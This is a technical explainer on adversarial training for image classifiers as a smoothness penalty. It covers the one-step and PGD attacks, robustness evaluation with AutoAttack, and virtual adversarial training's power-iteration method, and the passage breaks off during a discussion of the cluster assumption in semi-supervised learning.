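# Adversarial training as a smoothness penalty: virtual adversarial training, DIRT-T and TRADES

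## Neural classifiers, small perturbations and adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a neural network on inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly to make the network's answer as wrong as possible. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "cat" and "truck", after they found that changes too small for a person to see could make a good classifier fail. Adversarial training can also be seen as a penalty on roughness, because if a network's output barely changes under the worst small alteration, it varies slowly around each image. Three methods published between 2015 and 2019 use this penalty explicitly, for quite different purposes.

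### What a classifier computes

CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A picture of a cat from this dataset is therefore a list $x$ of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1.

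A classifier turns $x$ into one score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ (the "logits"), and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y=k\,|\,x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These ten probabilities are the output distribution, $p(y|x)$. Suppose the network gives the picture 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog, and spreads the last 0.1 over the other eight classes. Its answer is the class with the highest probability, here cat. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest probability, so a tiny change to the input can change the answer.

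Training needs a measure of how wrong an output is, usually the cross-entropy. For a labelled image, this is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so for the cat it is $-\log 0.7 \approx 0.36$. Training lowers the average cross-entropy by adjusting the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its scores.

Comparing two outputs with each other takes a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

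$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If a small change to the picture lowers cat to 0.4 and raises dog to 0.5, the divergence from the old output to the new one is about 0.21. The order matters, since the divergence from the new output to the old one is about 0.23. Unlike cross-entropy, which requires a label for the picture, the KL divergence requires only the network's two outputs, so it can later be used to smooth a network on unlabelled images.

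Whether a change to the picture counts as small depends on how its size is measured. The change, or perturbation, is a list $\delta$ of 3,072 numbers added to $x$. Its ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The perturbation ball of radius ε contains all inputs within distance ε of the picture in the stated norm. A common ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets all 3,072 values change at once by up to eight brightness steps out of 255. If they all change by eight steps, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, used an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for the same dataset. That ball excludes this perturbation, but it allows a single value to change by half the full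 range, which the ℓ∞ ball does not.

MNIST and SVHN also recur in this literature. MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. SVHN consists of colour images of digits cropped from Google Street View photographs of house numbers, with varied backgrounds. JuliaHub's *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset* lists 73,257 training digits, 26,032 test digits and 531,131 extra training digits. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, list 0.031 as a typical perturbation radius for both SVHN and CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST, though other work on MNIST uses radii up to 0.3. MNIST tolerates larger perturbations because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank.

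### Adversarial examples and the one-step attack

An adversarial example is an input that is very close to a real one but that the network gets wrong. Christian Szegedy and several collaborators reported the phenomenon in neural networks in 2013. They also found that the same altered image often fooled networks with different designs, trained on different subsets of the data, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) recount in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Research on the phenomenon continues, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

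Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simple explanation. Consider a single score that is just a weighted sum of the inputs, $w^\top x$. A perturbation changes it by $w^\top \delta$. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the most damaging choice moves every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the score then shifts by $\epsilon m n$. No single input has moved by more than ε, but the effect grows with the number of inputs, and an image has thousands. Deep networks are not linear, but the researchers argued that common designs come close enough for the same trick to work. They took the gradient of the loss $L$ (the cross-entropy, for a network with weights θ) with respect to the image and used only its signs:

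$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, and it requires one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made a deep maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Szegedy's earlier group had tried training on adversarial examples, but finding each one took an expensive search. The one-step attack made the idea cheap. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised an equal mix of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its altered copy, recomputing the copies as the network changed:

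$$\tfrac{1}{2} L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} L\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)$$

Adversarial training cut the error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also cut the error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network and a better stopping rule. Adversarial training therefore began partly as a way to make a classifier more accurate on ordinary images. The 17.9% figure is less reliable than the error rates on ordinary digits, because it was measured with the same weak attack that the network had trained on.

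### Training against a stronger search

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, showed how much that matters. When they trained networks on one-step examples at large radii, the networks overfitted to those particular examples and had no robustness at all against a more patient attack. Their remedy was to state the goal first and choose the algorithm afterwards:

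$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation in the ball that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss, averaged over the data. If the worst-case loss is small, no perturbation in the ball can fool the network, whichever attack produces it. Unlike the equal mix above, this objective has no separate term for the clean image.

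Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The search begins at a random point in the ball and repeats a small gradient-sign step of size η, followed by a projection Π that returns any value that has left the ball to its edge:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

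The network then takes an ordinary training step on the final point. To test whether the search keeps getting stuck at poor local maxima, the team restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images. They found many distinct maxima, but the loss values were closely clustered, with no outliers. This is good evidence that PGD finds about the worst perturbation that gradient methods can find, though there may be worse ones that these methods can't reach.

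On MNIST, at ε = 0.3, the resulting network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10, where at a radius of 8/255 the network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same design trained normally reached 95.2% on clean images, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points, whereas the one-step method had raised it on MNIST. The min-max problem remains the common formulation of adversarial training, according to *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

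### What "smoother" means

All of this is about how fast the output changes as the image changes. The local Lipschitz constant makes that exact. In the definition that Yang and colleagues use, a function $f$ with one output per class is $L$-locally Lipschitz at radius $r$ around $x$ if, for every class $i$ and every $x'$ within distance $r$,

$$|f(x)_i - f(x')_i| \le L \cdot \mathrm{dist}(x, x')$$

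The local Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ that works (here $L$ is a number, not the loss). For the cat image, dog can overtake cat only if the gap of 0.5 between their probabilities closes, which requires at least one of them to change by at least 0.25. In a ball of radius 0.031, a constant below about 8 rules this out. Smoothness alone is not enough, since a network that gives every image the same output is perfectly smooth, so each method pairs its penalty with a term that rewards correct answers.

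"Smooth" here means smooth in the input, which is different from having small weights. Standard training often adds a penalty on the size of the weights, but in a deep network many sets of weights can produce the same function. For example, the common ReLU units pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so doubling a layer's incoming weights and biases and halving its outgoing weights changes the weight penalty without changing the network's output. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) argue in *Virtual Adversarial Training* that a weight penalty gives the user little control over how a deep network behaves, whereas a penalty on the output distribution does not depend on how the weights encode it.

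Why go to the trouble of finding the worst perturbation, when adding random noise to the training images is so much simpler? Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what noise does. For a squared-error loss and small noise of variance σ² on each input, training with noise is equivalent to training without it and adding the penalty

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_k \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

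averaged over the images, where $y_k$ is the network's $k$-th output. So noise does smooth the network. (For cross-entropy the result is similar, with an extra factor that depends on the output.) But the sum treats all input directions alike, and an adversary does not. Suppose the output is steep along a single direction among the 3,072 and flat along the rest. Random noise has a total length of about 55σ, since 55 is roughly the square root of 3,072, yet only about σ of that falls along the steep direction. An adversary with the same total length puts all of it there and moves the output 55 times as far. Training with noise hardly registers a slope that an attack can exploit in full.

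As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with random noise on every pixel, at the same ε as the attack. These networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial digits, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network with no defence. Miyato and colleagues concluded that if the output is much more sensitive in some directions than in others, it makes little sense to smooth it equally in all of them.

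### Measuring robustness without fooling oneself

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. According to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), computing robust accuracy exactly is in general NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently for all networks. Researchers instead attack the network and count the images it still classifies correctly. This estimate can be too high but not too low, because a better attack might cause more errors.

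Attacks can greatly overestimate a network's robustness when its gradients are masked, meaning that they are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, found that seven relied on this effect, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Masking can arise unintentionally. If the network gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A masked network can also be mistaken for a smooth one, because masked models tend to have very smooth losses near the data, as *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) notes. The local Lipschitz constant is a more reliable measure of smoothness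 than the gradient at the image itself, since it covers every point within the radius, including any sudden jump near the edge.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, is the standard precaution. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which uses a loss unaffected by rescaling the model's scores. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of all but one of 49 published models, and by more than ten points for 13 of them. For a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, robust accuracy was 79.67% under the PGD version that uses cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% under all four attacks. The robust accuracy of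 the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's team fell only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, which fits the view of Athalye and colleagues that PGD training does not work by masking gradients.

### Three problems, one penalty

Virtual adversarial training came first, in 2015, with an extended version in 2017. It addressed a shortage of labels. Adversarial training as described so far needs the correct class of every image to determine which perturbation is harmful. Miyato and colleagues instead looked for the perturbation that most changes the network's current prediction, which they could also do on unlabelled images. They aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary test images.

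VADA and DIRT-T followed in 2018. They adapt a classifier from labelled images of one kind to unlabelled images of another, such as from MNIST digits to photographs of house numbers. Both rely on the cluster assumption, that images of the same class lie together in clusters, and use the smoothness penalty to help keep the decision boundary from crossing those clusters.

In 2019, TRADES again used the penalty to defend against attacks. It was designed to make a classifier robust while losing as little accuracy on clean images as possible. It treats separately the images that a network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push them across.

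## Virtual adversarial training: smoothing without labels

*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced the single substitution that lets virtual adversarial training work without labels, and four of its five authors kept it in a 2017 extension.

### The prediction stands in for the label

Let $q(y|x)$ be the true distribution of classes for an image, $r$ a perturbation and $D$ some measure of how far apart two distributions are. Adversarial training lowers

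$$D\big[q(y|x),\; p(y|x+r,\theta)\big]$$

for the $r$ in the ball that makes it largest. Goodfellow and colleagues filled in $q$ by giving the labelled class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. For an unlabelled image there is no such answer to fill in, so Miyato and colleagues use the network's current output, $p(y|x,\hat\theta)$, where $\hat\theta$ stands for the weights at this moment of training. The perturbation that does the most damage is then

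$$r_{\text{vadv}} = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(y|x,\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(y|x+r,\hat\theta)\big]$$

and the damage it does is

$$\mathrm{LDS}(x,\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(y|x,\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(y|x+r_{\text{vadv}},\theta)\big]$$

The first is the virtual adversarial perturbation ("virtual" because the prediction acts as a virtual label). The second is the local distributional smoothness, which is the smoothness penalty for a single image. Training minimises the cross-entropy on the labelled images plus α times the average penalty over all images, labelled or not:

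$$\ell(\theta) + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathrm{LDS}(x,\theta)$$

The substitution is reasonable when the network has trained on many labelled images, because its predictions are then close to the truth. When a prediction is wrong, the penalty pushes the predictions for nearby images toward the wrong answer just as strongly as it would toward the right one. Suppose the picture that the network scores 0.7 for cat and 0.2 for dog really shows a dog. A search that uses the true label will look for a perturbation that lowers the dog probability further. The virtual search may well find one that raises it, and training will then suppress a change that would have improved the prediction.

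The 2015 and 2017 papers define local distributional smoothness with opposite signs. In 2015 it was minus the divergence, so its value was near zero for a smooth network and very negative for a rough one, and training raised it. The 2017 paper dropped the minus sign, so a large value now means a rough network, despite the name. The change was not made consistently. In the 2017 description of a training run on MNIST, the smoother network has a higher penalty than the baseline, which makes sense only under the old sign. Other papers, such as *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), also kept the old sign. In this report, the smoothness penalty is the positive divergence, and smaller means smoother.

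### Finding the worst direction

With a label, one gradient at the image itself is enough to find a damaging direction. Without one, that gradient is exactly zero. To see why, let a small perturbation change the probability of class $k$ from $p_k$ to $p_k + e_k$. The divergence between the old output and the new one is approximately

$$-\sum_k e_k + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{e_k^2}{p_k}$$

Probabilities always add up to 1, so gains in some classes cancel losses in others, and the first sum is zero. This is expected, because the divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, which puts its minimum at the unperturbed image. The gradient is zero there, so a gradient step from that point leaves the image unchanged.

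The shape of the bowl still tells us which way it rises fastest. The second sum is quadratic in the perturbation, so for small $r$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to the perturbation, taken at $r = 0$. (The 2015 paper leaves out the ½, which does not affect the direction.) An eigenvector of $H$ is a direction that $H$ only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Under an ℓ2 limit, the quadratic is largest when $r$ lies along the eigenvector $u$ with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, and uses the full length ε. The penalty is then about $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_1$.

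Computing $u$ directly is impractical during training. For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries, and the work of finding its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of rows. Miyato and colleagues avoid this computation with two standard numerical methods.

Power iteration finds the leading eigenvector $u$ by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $H$. It starts from a random direction $d$ of length 1, which is a weighted sum of the eigenvectors. Multiplying by $H$ scales each component by its eigenvalue, so the share of $u$ grows relative to the rest. Rescaling the result to length 1 and repeating makes $d$ converge to the line through $u$, unless the starting direction was exactly perpendicular to $u$.

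The other trick, a finite difference, supplies the product $Hd$ without $H$. A Hessian describes how the gradient changes from place to place, so one can take the gradient of the divergence at a tiny distance ξ along $d$, subtract the gradient at zero, and divide by ξ:

$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla_r D\big|_{r=\xi d} - \nabla_r D\big|_{r=0}}{\xi} = \frac{\nabla_r D\big|_{r=\xi d}}{\xi}$$

The vanishing gradient, which was the obstacle, now saves a computation. The division by ξ doesn't matter either, because the rescaling undoes it. For each batch of images the whole procedure is:

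1. Draw a random direction $d$ of length 1 for each image.
2. Compute the output for the clean image and for $x + \xi d$, with ξ = 10⁻⁶, and take the gradient $g$ of their divergence with respect to the perturbation.
3. Replace $d$ by $g/\|g\|_2$. Steps 2 and 3 run $K$ times in total, usually once.
4. Set $r_{\text{vadv}} = \epsilon d$.
5. Add α times the divergence between the outputs for $x$ and $x + r_{\text{vadv}}$ to the loss, and update the weights.

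(The algorithm listing in the 2017 paper omits the factor ε in step 4, although the equations include it.)

The vanishing gradient still causes problems in practice. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, use the same kind of penalty to keep the actions of simulated robot controllers stable when sensor readings change slightly. The usual code for this searched by gradient steps with random noise added to move the search off the starting point, where the gradient vanishes. A bug made the noise far too small early in training, and most later codebases inherited it. In their tests, one power iteration estimated the penalty better than ten noisy gradient steps. These tests used an ℓ∞ ball and far fewer input dimensions than an image has, so the result applies only loosely to image classifiers.

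Other fields have also adopted the method. *CPDA* (2026) applies the penalty to time series, and *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) repeats the derivation for a network that identifies how a radio signal is encoded.

### The Hessian is a Fisher information matrix

The matrix $H$ has a simple explicit form. For small $r$, the change $e_k$ is the gradient of $p_k$ multiplied by $r$. Putting this into the quadratic sum above gives

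$$H = \sum_k p_k\, g_k g_k^\top, \qquad g_k = \nabla_x \log p(y=k|x)$$

This is the Fisher information matrix from statistics, which measures how fast a distribution changes with its parameters. The parameters are usually the model's weights, but here they are the image. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) made this connection in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* and used it to build an attack that moves an image along the leading eigenvector. Their definition leads to the same matrix as the one in the 2015 paper, although they remark that the two matrices are different. Defences also began to target the size of the leading eigenvalue, as in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information* (2019).

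The formula also shows that $H$ has few nonzero eigenvalues. It is a sum of one term per class, and each term contributes a single direction. The total probability is always 1, so its gradient, $\sum_k p_k g_k$, is zero, which makes these directions linearly dependent. With $C$ classes, $H$ therefore has at most $C-1$ nonzero eigenvalues. *Model-centric Data Manifold* (Grementieri and Fioresi, 2021) proves this bound and applies it to common datasets. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs and at most nine directions that affect the output to second order. An image from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, has 150,528 inputs and at most 999 such directions.

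This partly explains why a single power iteration works. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions has only about 5% of its length inside the nine-dimensional space that matters, but one multiplication by $H$ removes everything outside that space. The remaining task is to find the dominant eigenvector in a mixture of at most nine.

How good that mixture is depends on the eigenvalues. If one is much larger than the others, $d$ already points almost along $u$. If all nine are equal, $d$ could point anywhere in the space, but every direction in that space gives the maximum penalty. The approximation is worse between these extremes. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is twice the size of eight equal others, and the random start contains equal amounts of each eigenvector. One iteration then reaches about 67% of the maximum penalty, and two reach 83%. A random direction with no iteration would reach less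 than 0.2% on average.

Miyato and colleagues compared different numbers of iterations, $K$, on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images and the rest unlabelled. The test error was 14.18% with $K = 1$, 14.19% with $K = 2$ and 14.25% with $K = 4$. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The smoothness of the trained networks changed markedly between $K = 0$, a purely random perturbation, and $K = 1$, but hardly changed after that. They concluded that the largest eigenvalue is far greater than the second. That's plausible, though equal eigenvalues would produce the same result. They also warn that one iteration may not be enough for other datasets and models.

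*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the approximation by computing the leading eigenvector of $H$ exactly from a small matrix. The matrix has one row and one column per class, so it is 10 by 10 for CIFAR-10, and its entries are $\sqrt{p_j p_k}\; g_j^\top g_k$. Building it requires the gradient $g_k$ for every class, which means ten gradients for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet. The finite difference needs one gradient per iteration, regardless of the number of classes.

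### A classifier with two inputs

A very small example makes all of this concrete. Consider a logistic classifier, which has two classes and no hidden layers. It computes a weighted sum of two inputs and converts it into the probability $p$ of the first class:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top x + b)}}, \qquad w = (3, 4)$$

Suppose that at some input $p = 0.8$, and let ε = 0.1. For this classifier the Fisher formula reduces to

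$$H = p(1-p)\,ww^\top = 0.16\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12 \\ 12 & 16 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.44 & 1.92 \\ 1.92 & 2.56 \end{pmatrix}$$

With two classes, $H$ has at most one nonzero eigenvalue. Here it is $0.16 \times 25 = 4$, and its eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the weights. Moving at right angles to it, along (0.8, −0.6), leaves the output unchanged. One power iteration finds this eigenvector exactly. Multiplying the starting vector (1, 0) by $H$ gives (1.44, 1.92), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8).

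The virtual adversarial perturbation is (0.06, 0.08), and the approximate penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1^2 \times 4 = 0.02$. The opposite perturbation, (−0.06, −0.08), has the same approximate penalty because squaring removes the sign, but the exact divergences differ. Adding the perturbation raises $p$ to 0.868, a divergence of about 0.018, while subtracting it lowers $p$ to 0.708, a divergence of about 0.022. Subtracting is the true worst case, since it moves the input towards the decision boundary, but the algorithm cannot distinguish the two. It returns whichever direction is closer to its random start, so a start at (−1, 0) would have given the direction (−0.6, −0.8).

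The wrong sign matters little at this radius but a lot at ε = 1, where the approximate penalty is 2 and the exact divergences are about 2.42 towards the boundary and 0.78 away from it. In their attack, Zhao and colleagues chose the sign by flipping the perturbation if it failed to raise the loss on the correct class, which again requires a label. In the logistic example, a label would add only the sign, because the gradient of the cross-entropy lies along the same line as the perturbation.

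### What the gradient leaves out, and the cost

The network's weights affect the penalty through the output for the perturbed image, the output for the clean image, and the perturbation itself. To update the weights, virtual adversarial training differentiates the penalty only through the output for the perturbed image and treats the other two as constants.

Miyato and colleagues found in 2015 that the perturbation changes erratically as the weights change, and that including this dependence made the regularisation ineffective. They therefore held the perturbation constant, and found that also holding the clean output constant further improved accuracy on new data. With both held constant, the penalty pulls the prediction for the perturbed image towards the prediction for the clean one at each step. It doesn't directly pull the clean prediction towards the perturbed one, but changing one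 prediction still affects the other because they share weights.

Each update in virtual adversarial training takes $K + 2$ backpropagations (backward passes through the network that produce gradients): one for each of the $K$ power iterations, one for the penalty and one for the cross-entropy. With $K = 1$ that is three, compared with one in ordinary training, so training takes at most about three times as much computation.

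### A penalty on the function

Miyato and colleagues call the penalty parametrisation invariant, meaning that it does not depend on how the weights encode a function. In their definition, if $\theta^*$ minimises the objective, rewriting the model in terms of new parameters $\eta = f(\theta)$ moves the minimum to $f(\theta^*)$, which describes the same output distribution.

Their example is linear regression, where the model predicts a number $\theta^\top x$ with Gaussian noise of variance σ². The smoothness penalty, which is the largest divergence within radius ε, is then $\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2 / 2\sigma^2$. This is proportional to the ordinary penalty on squared weights. The two penalties differ once each weight is written as the cube of a new parameter, $\theta = \eta^3$. In a model with a single weight of 8, η is 2, so the penalty on squared parameters drops from 64 to 4, even though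 the model's predictions and the smoothness penalty stay the same.

This invariance concerns only where the minimum lies. Gradient descent may still take a different route to it, or end up in a different place, when the parameters change. The invariance also doesn't extend to the inputs. The radius ε is a length in input space, so rescaling the pixels changes which perturbations count as small. The CIFAR-10 experiments used images whitened by a linear transformation that removes the correlations between pixels, so their radius can't be compared with one in pixel values.

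### Worst-case against random smoothing

To find out whether the search for the worst direction is worth the trouble, Miyato and colleagues ran the same method with $K = 0$ as a control. This random perturbation training penalises the change in output under a random perturbation of length ε. Averaged over all directions, with $n$ inputs and a small radius, the two penalties are

$$\text{random: } \frac{\epsilon^2}{2n}\sum_i \lambda_i \qquad\qquad \text{worst-case: } \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\lambda_1$$

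The random version penalises the sum of the eigenvalues, while the worst-case version penalises only the largest. In the logistic example the random penalty is 0.01, half the worst-case penalty. The gap is larger for an MNIST digit, which has 784 inputs. There $H$ has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, so at equal radii the random penalty is at most 9/784, or about 1/87, of the worst-case penalty. A random perturbation would have to be at least nine times as long to give the same penalty. The search ranges in the MNIST experiments reflect this difference, with radii up to 50 for random perturbations and up to 5 for virtual adversarial ones.

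A small experiment in the 2015 paper shows that training with random perturbations can fail to smooth a network. The group placed 20 training points on two curves in a plane, either interlocking half-moons or concentric circles, embedded the plane in 500 dimensions, and trained a network with one hidden layer to tell the curves apart. Of six training methods, only adversarial and virtual adversarial training produced a sensible boundary. On the half-moons, the average smoothness penalty was 0.17 for both methods and 1.30 without regularisation, and random perturbations left the network rougher than no regularisation did. A penalty on the weights could make the network very smooth, but only with a loss of accuracy.

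Random smoothing did much better on real images. The table shows the percentage test error when every training image has a label. The group chose the radius for each method using held-out images, and averaged the results over ten runs for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothness penalty | 1.11 | 6.67 |
| Random perturbations | 0.84 | 6.30 |
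| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 0.79 | – |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 0.71 | – |
| Virtual adversarial training | 0.64 | 5.81 |

On MNIST, virtual adversarial training removed 42% of the errors of a network with four fully connected hidden layers and no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Random perturbations alone accounted for more than half of that improvement. On CIFAR-10, the method removed 13% of the errors of a convolutional network that already used dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and random perturbations accounted for a little under half of that improvement. Choosing the direction of smoothing therefore roughly doubled the improvement from smoothing in random directions.

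The advantage over ordinary adversarial training is less certain. The MNIST error rates of 0.71% and 0.64% differ by only seven digits out of 10,000, and another test set could easily narrow or reverse the gap. Still, a method that ignores the labels when choosing its perturbations did at least as well as one that uses them. Other methods of the time were more accurate on both datasets. Ladder networks, which learn to reconstruct their own hidden layers from noisy versions, had reached 0.57% error on MNIST, and a 190-layer DenseNet had reached 3.46% on CIFAR-10. The group deliberately used a middling architecture so that any gain would be due to the penalty.

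The worst direction may work better partly because it gives a less noisy training signal. A single random perturbation sometimes has a fair share of its length along the sensitive direction and sometimes almost none, so the gradient of the penalty fluctuates from step to step. On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues measured relative fluctuations up to three times as large for random perturbations as for virtual adversarial ones. Averaging nine independent perturbations should cut such fluctuations to a third, so they trained a network that way. They used a radius of 2.0 for both methods, tuned the smoothness weight for the random perturbations to 7, and left the weight for virtual adversarial training at 1. The network trained with nine random perturbations per step still had a higher error and was less smooth in its worst direction than the one trained with virtual adversarial perturbations.

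Noise is therefore not the whole explanation. The group believes that taking a maximum instead of an average is what matters. This fits their results but is slightly at odds with their conclusion about the eigenvalues. If $\lambda_1$ is much larger than the rest, the sum of the eigenvalues is nearly equal to $\lambda_1$, and at small radii the two methods penalise almost the same quantity at different strengths. A larger weight should then close most of the gap. It did not, probably because a radius of 2.0 is not small. A random perturbation of that length moves an MNIST digit by only about 0.07 along any particular direction, whereas the worst-case perturbation moves it by the full 2.0 and can reach outputs that the quadratic approximation does not describe.

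Smoothing in the worst direction also made the networks more resistant to perturbations. Miyato and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks, one with the penalty and one without, generated virtual adversarial perturbations from each, and tested both networks on both sets. At perturbation lengths around 1, where the images were visibly damaged but still mostly recognisable, the network trained with the penalty made far fewer errors on either set. This is a weak test by the standards of later robustness research, because the perturbations came from the same one-iteration search used in training, which leaves their sign arbitrary. It doesn't show how the network would have fared against PGD or AutoAttack.

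### One setting or two

The method has two settings, the radius ε and the weight α, but at small radii they act as one. Substituting the approximate penalty into the objective gives

$$\ell(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\epsilon^2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \lambda_1(x,\theta)$$

and only the product $\alpha\epsilon^2$ appears. In the logistic example, ε = 0.1 with α = 1 contributes 0.02 to the loss, and so does ε = 0.05 with α = 4. Miyato and colleagues accordingly fixed α at 1 in all their benchmark runs, after a search on MNIST had found that value best, and tuned only ε. They list this as a practical advantage over methods that model the images themselves, which often have many settings to adjust.

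At larger radii, α and ε have different effects. Raising α increases the penalty for the same change in output, whereas raising ε brings in more distant images, where the divergence no longer grows with the square of the distance. On CIFAR-10, when most of the images had no labels, the best radius was large enough to produce perturbed images that the group describes as "on the verge of total corruption". Accuracy fell above that radius because the penalty was then smoothing the network's output over images that no longer resembled anything in the data.

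## Learning from unlabelled images: smoothness and the cluster assumption

Virtual adversarial training can use unlabelled images, which ordinary model fitting ignores, as Grandvalet and Bengio pointed out in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004). Fitting a classifier means choosing weights that make the observed labels probable. An unlabelled image could belong to any class, and the class probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the image gives no reason to prefer one set of weights to another. Unlabelled images help only if we assume something about how an image's position in input space relates to its class.

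### From a few labels to a whole cluster

The usual choice is the cluster assumption, which Chapelle and Zien, in *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*, call the key to successful semi-supervised learning (learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data). Combined with a smoothness penalty, it gives the following argument:

1. Images form clusters, which are dense regions of input space with sparse regions between them.
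2. Images in the same cluster usually share a class.
3. A classifier that is smooth around every image cannot change its answer inside a dense cluster.
4. One labelled image therefore settles the answer for its whole cluster.

The textbook chapter *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006) argues from the existence of classes that points in the same cluster tend to share a class. If a dense continuum of objects joined two kinds, people would probably never have distinguished them. A class may still occupy several clusters, as long as two classes rarely share one. The chapter also gives an equivalent statement, that the decision boundary should lie in a sparse region, since a boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster in two. An image exactly on the boundary between handwritten 0s and 1s, for example, would probably look like a very elongated zero, which people seldom write.

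Suppose a classifier is smooth enough that no perturbation of length ε or less changes its answer at any image in a cluster. If every image in the cluster has another within distance ε, then each image gets the same answer as its neighbour and as every other image connected to it by a chain of such neighbours.

A smoothness penalty does not quite guarantee this, because it discourages changes in the output without forbidding them. With two classes, the cat probability can fall from 0.9 to 0.1 in ten steps of 0.08, and near 0.5 the divergence for each step is only about 0.013. A classifier's prediction can therefore change gradually from one class to the other inside a cluster.

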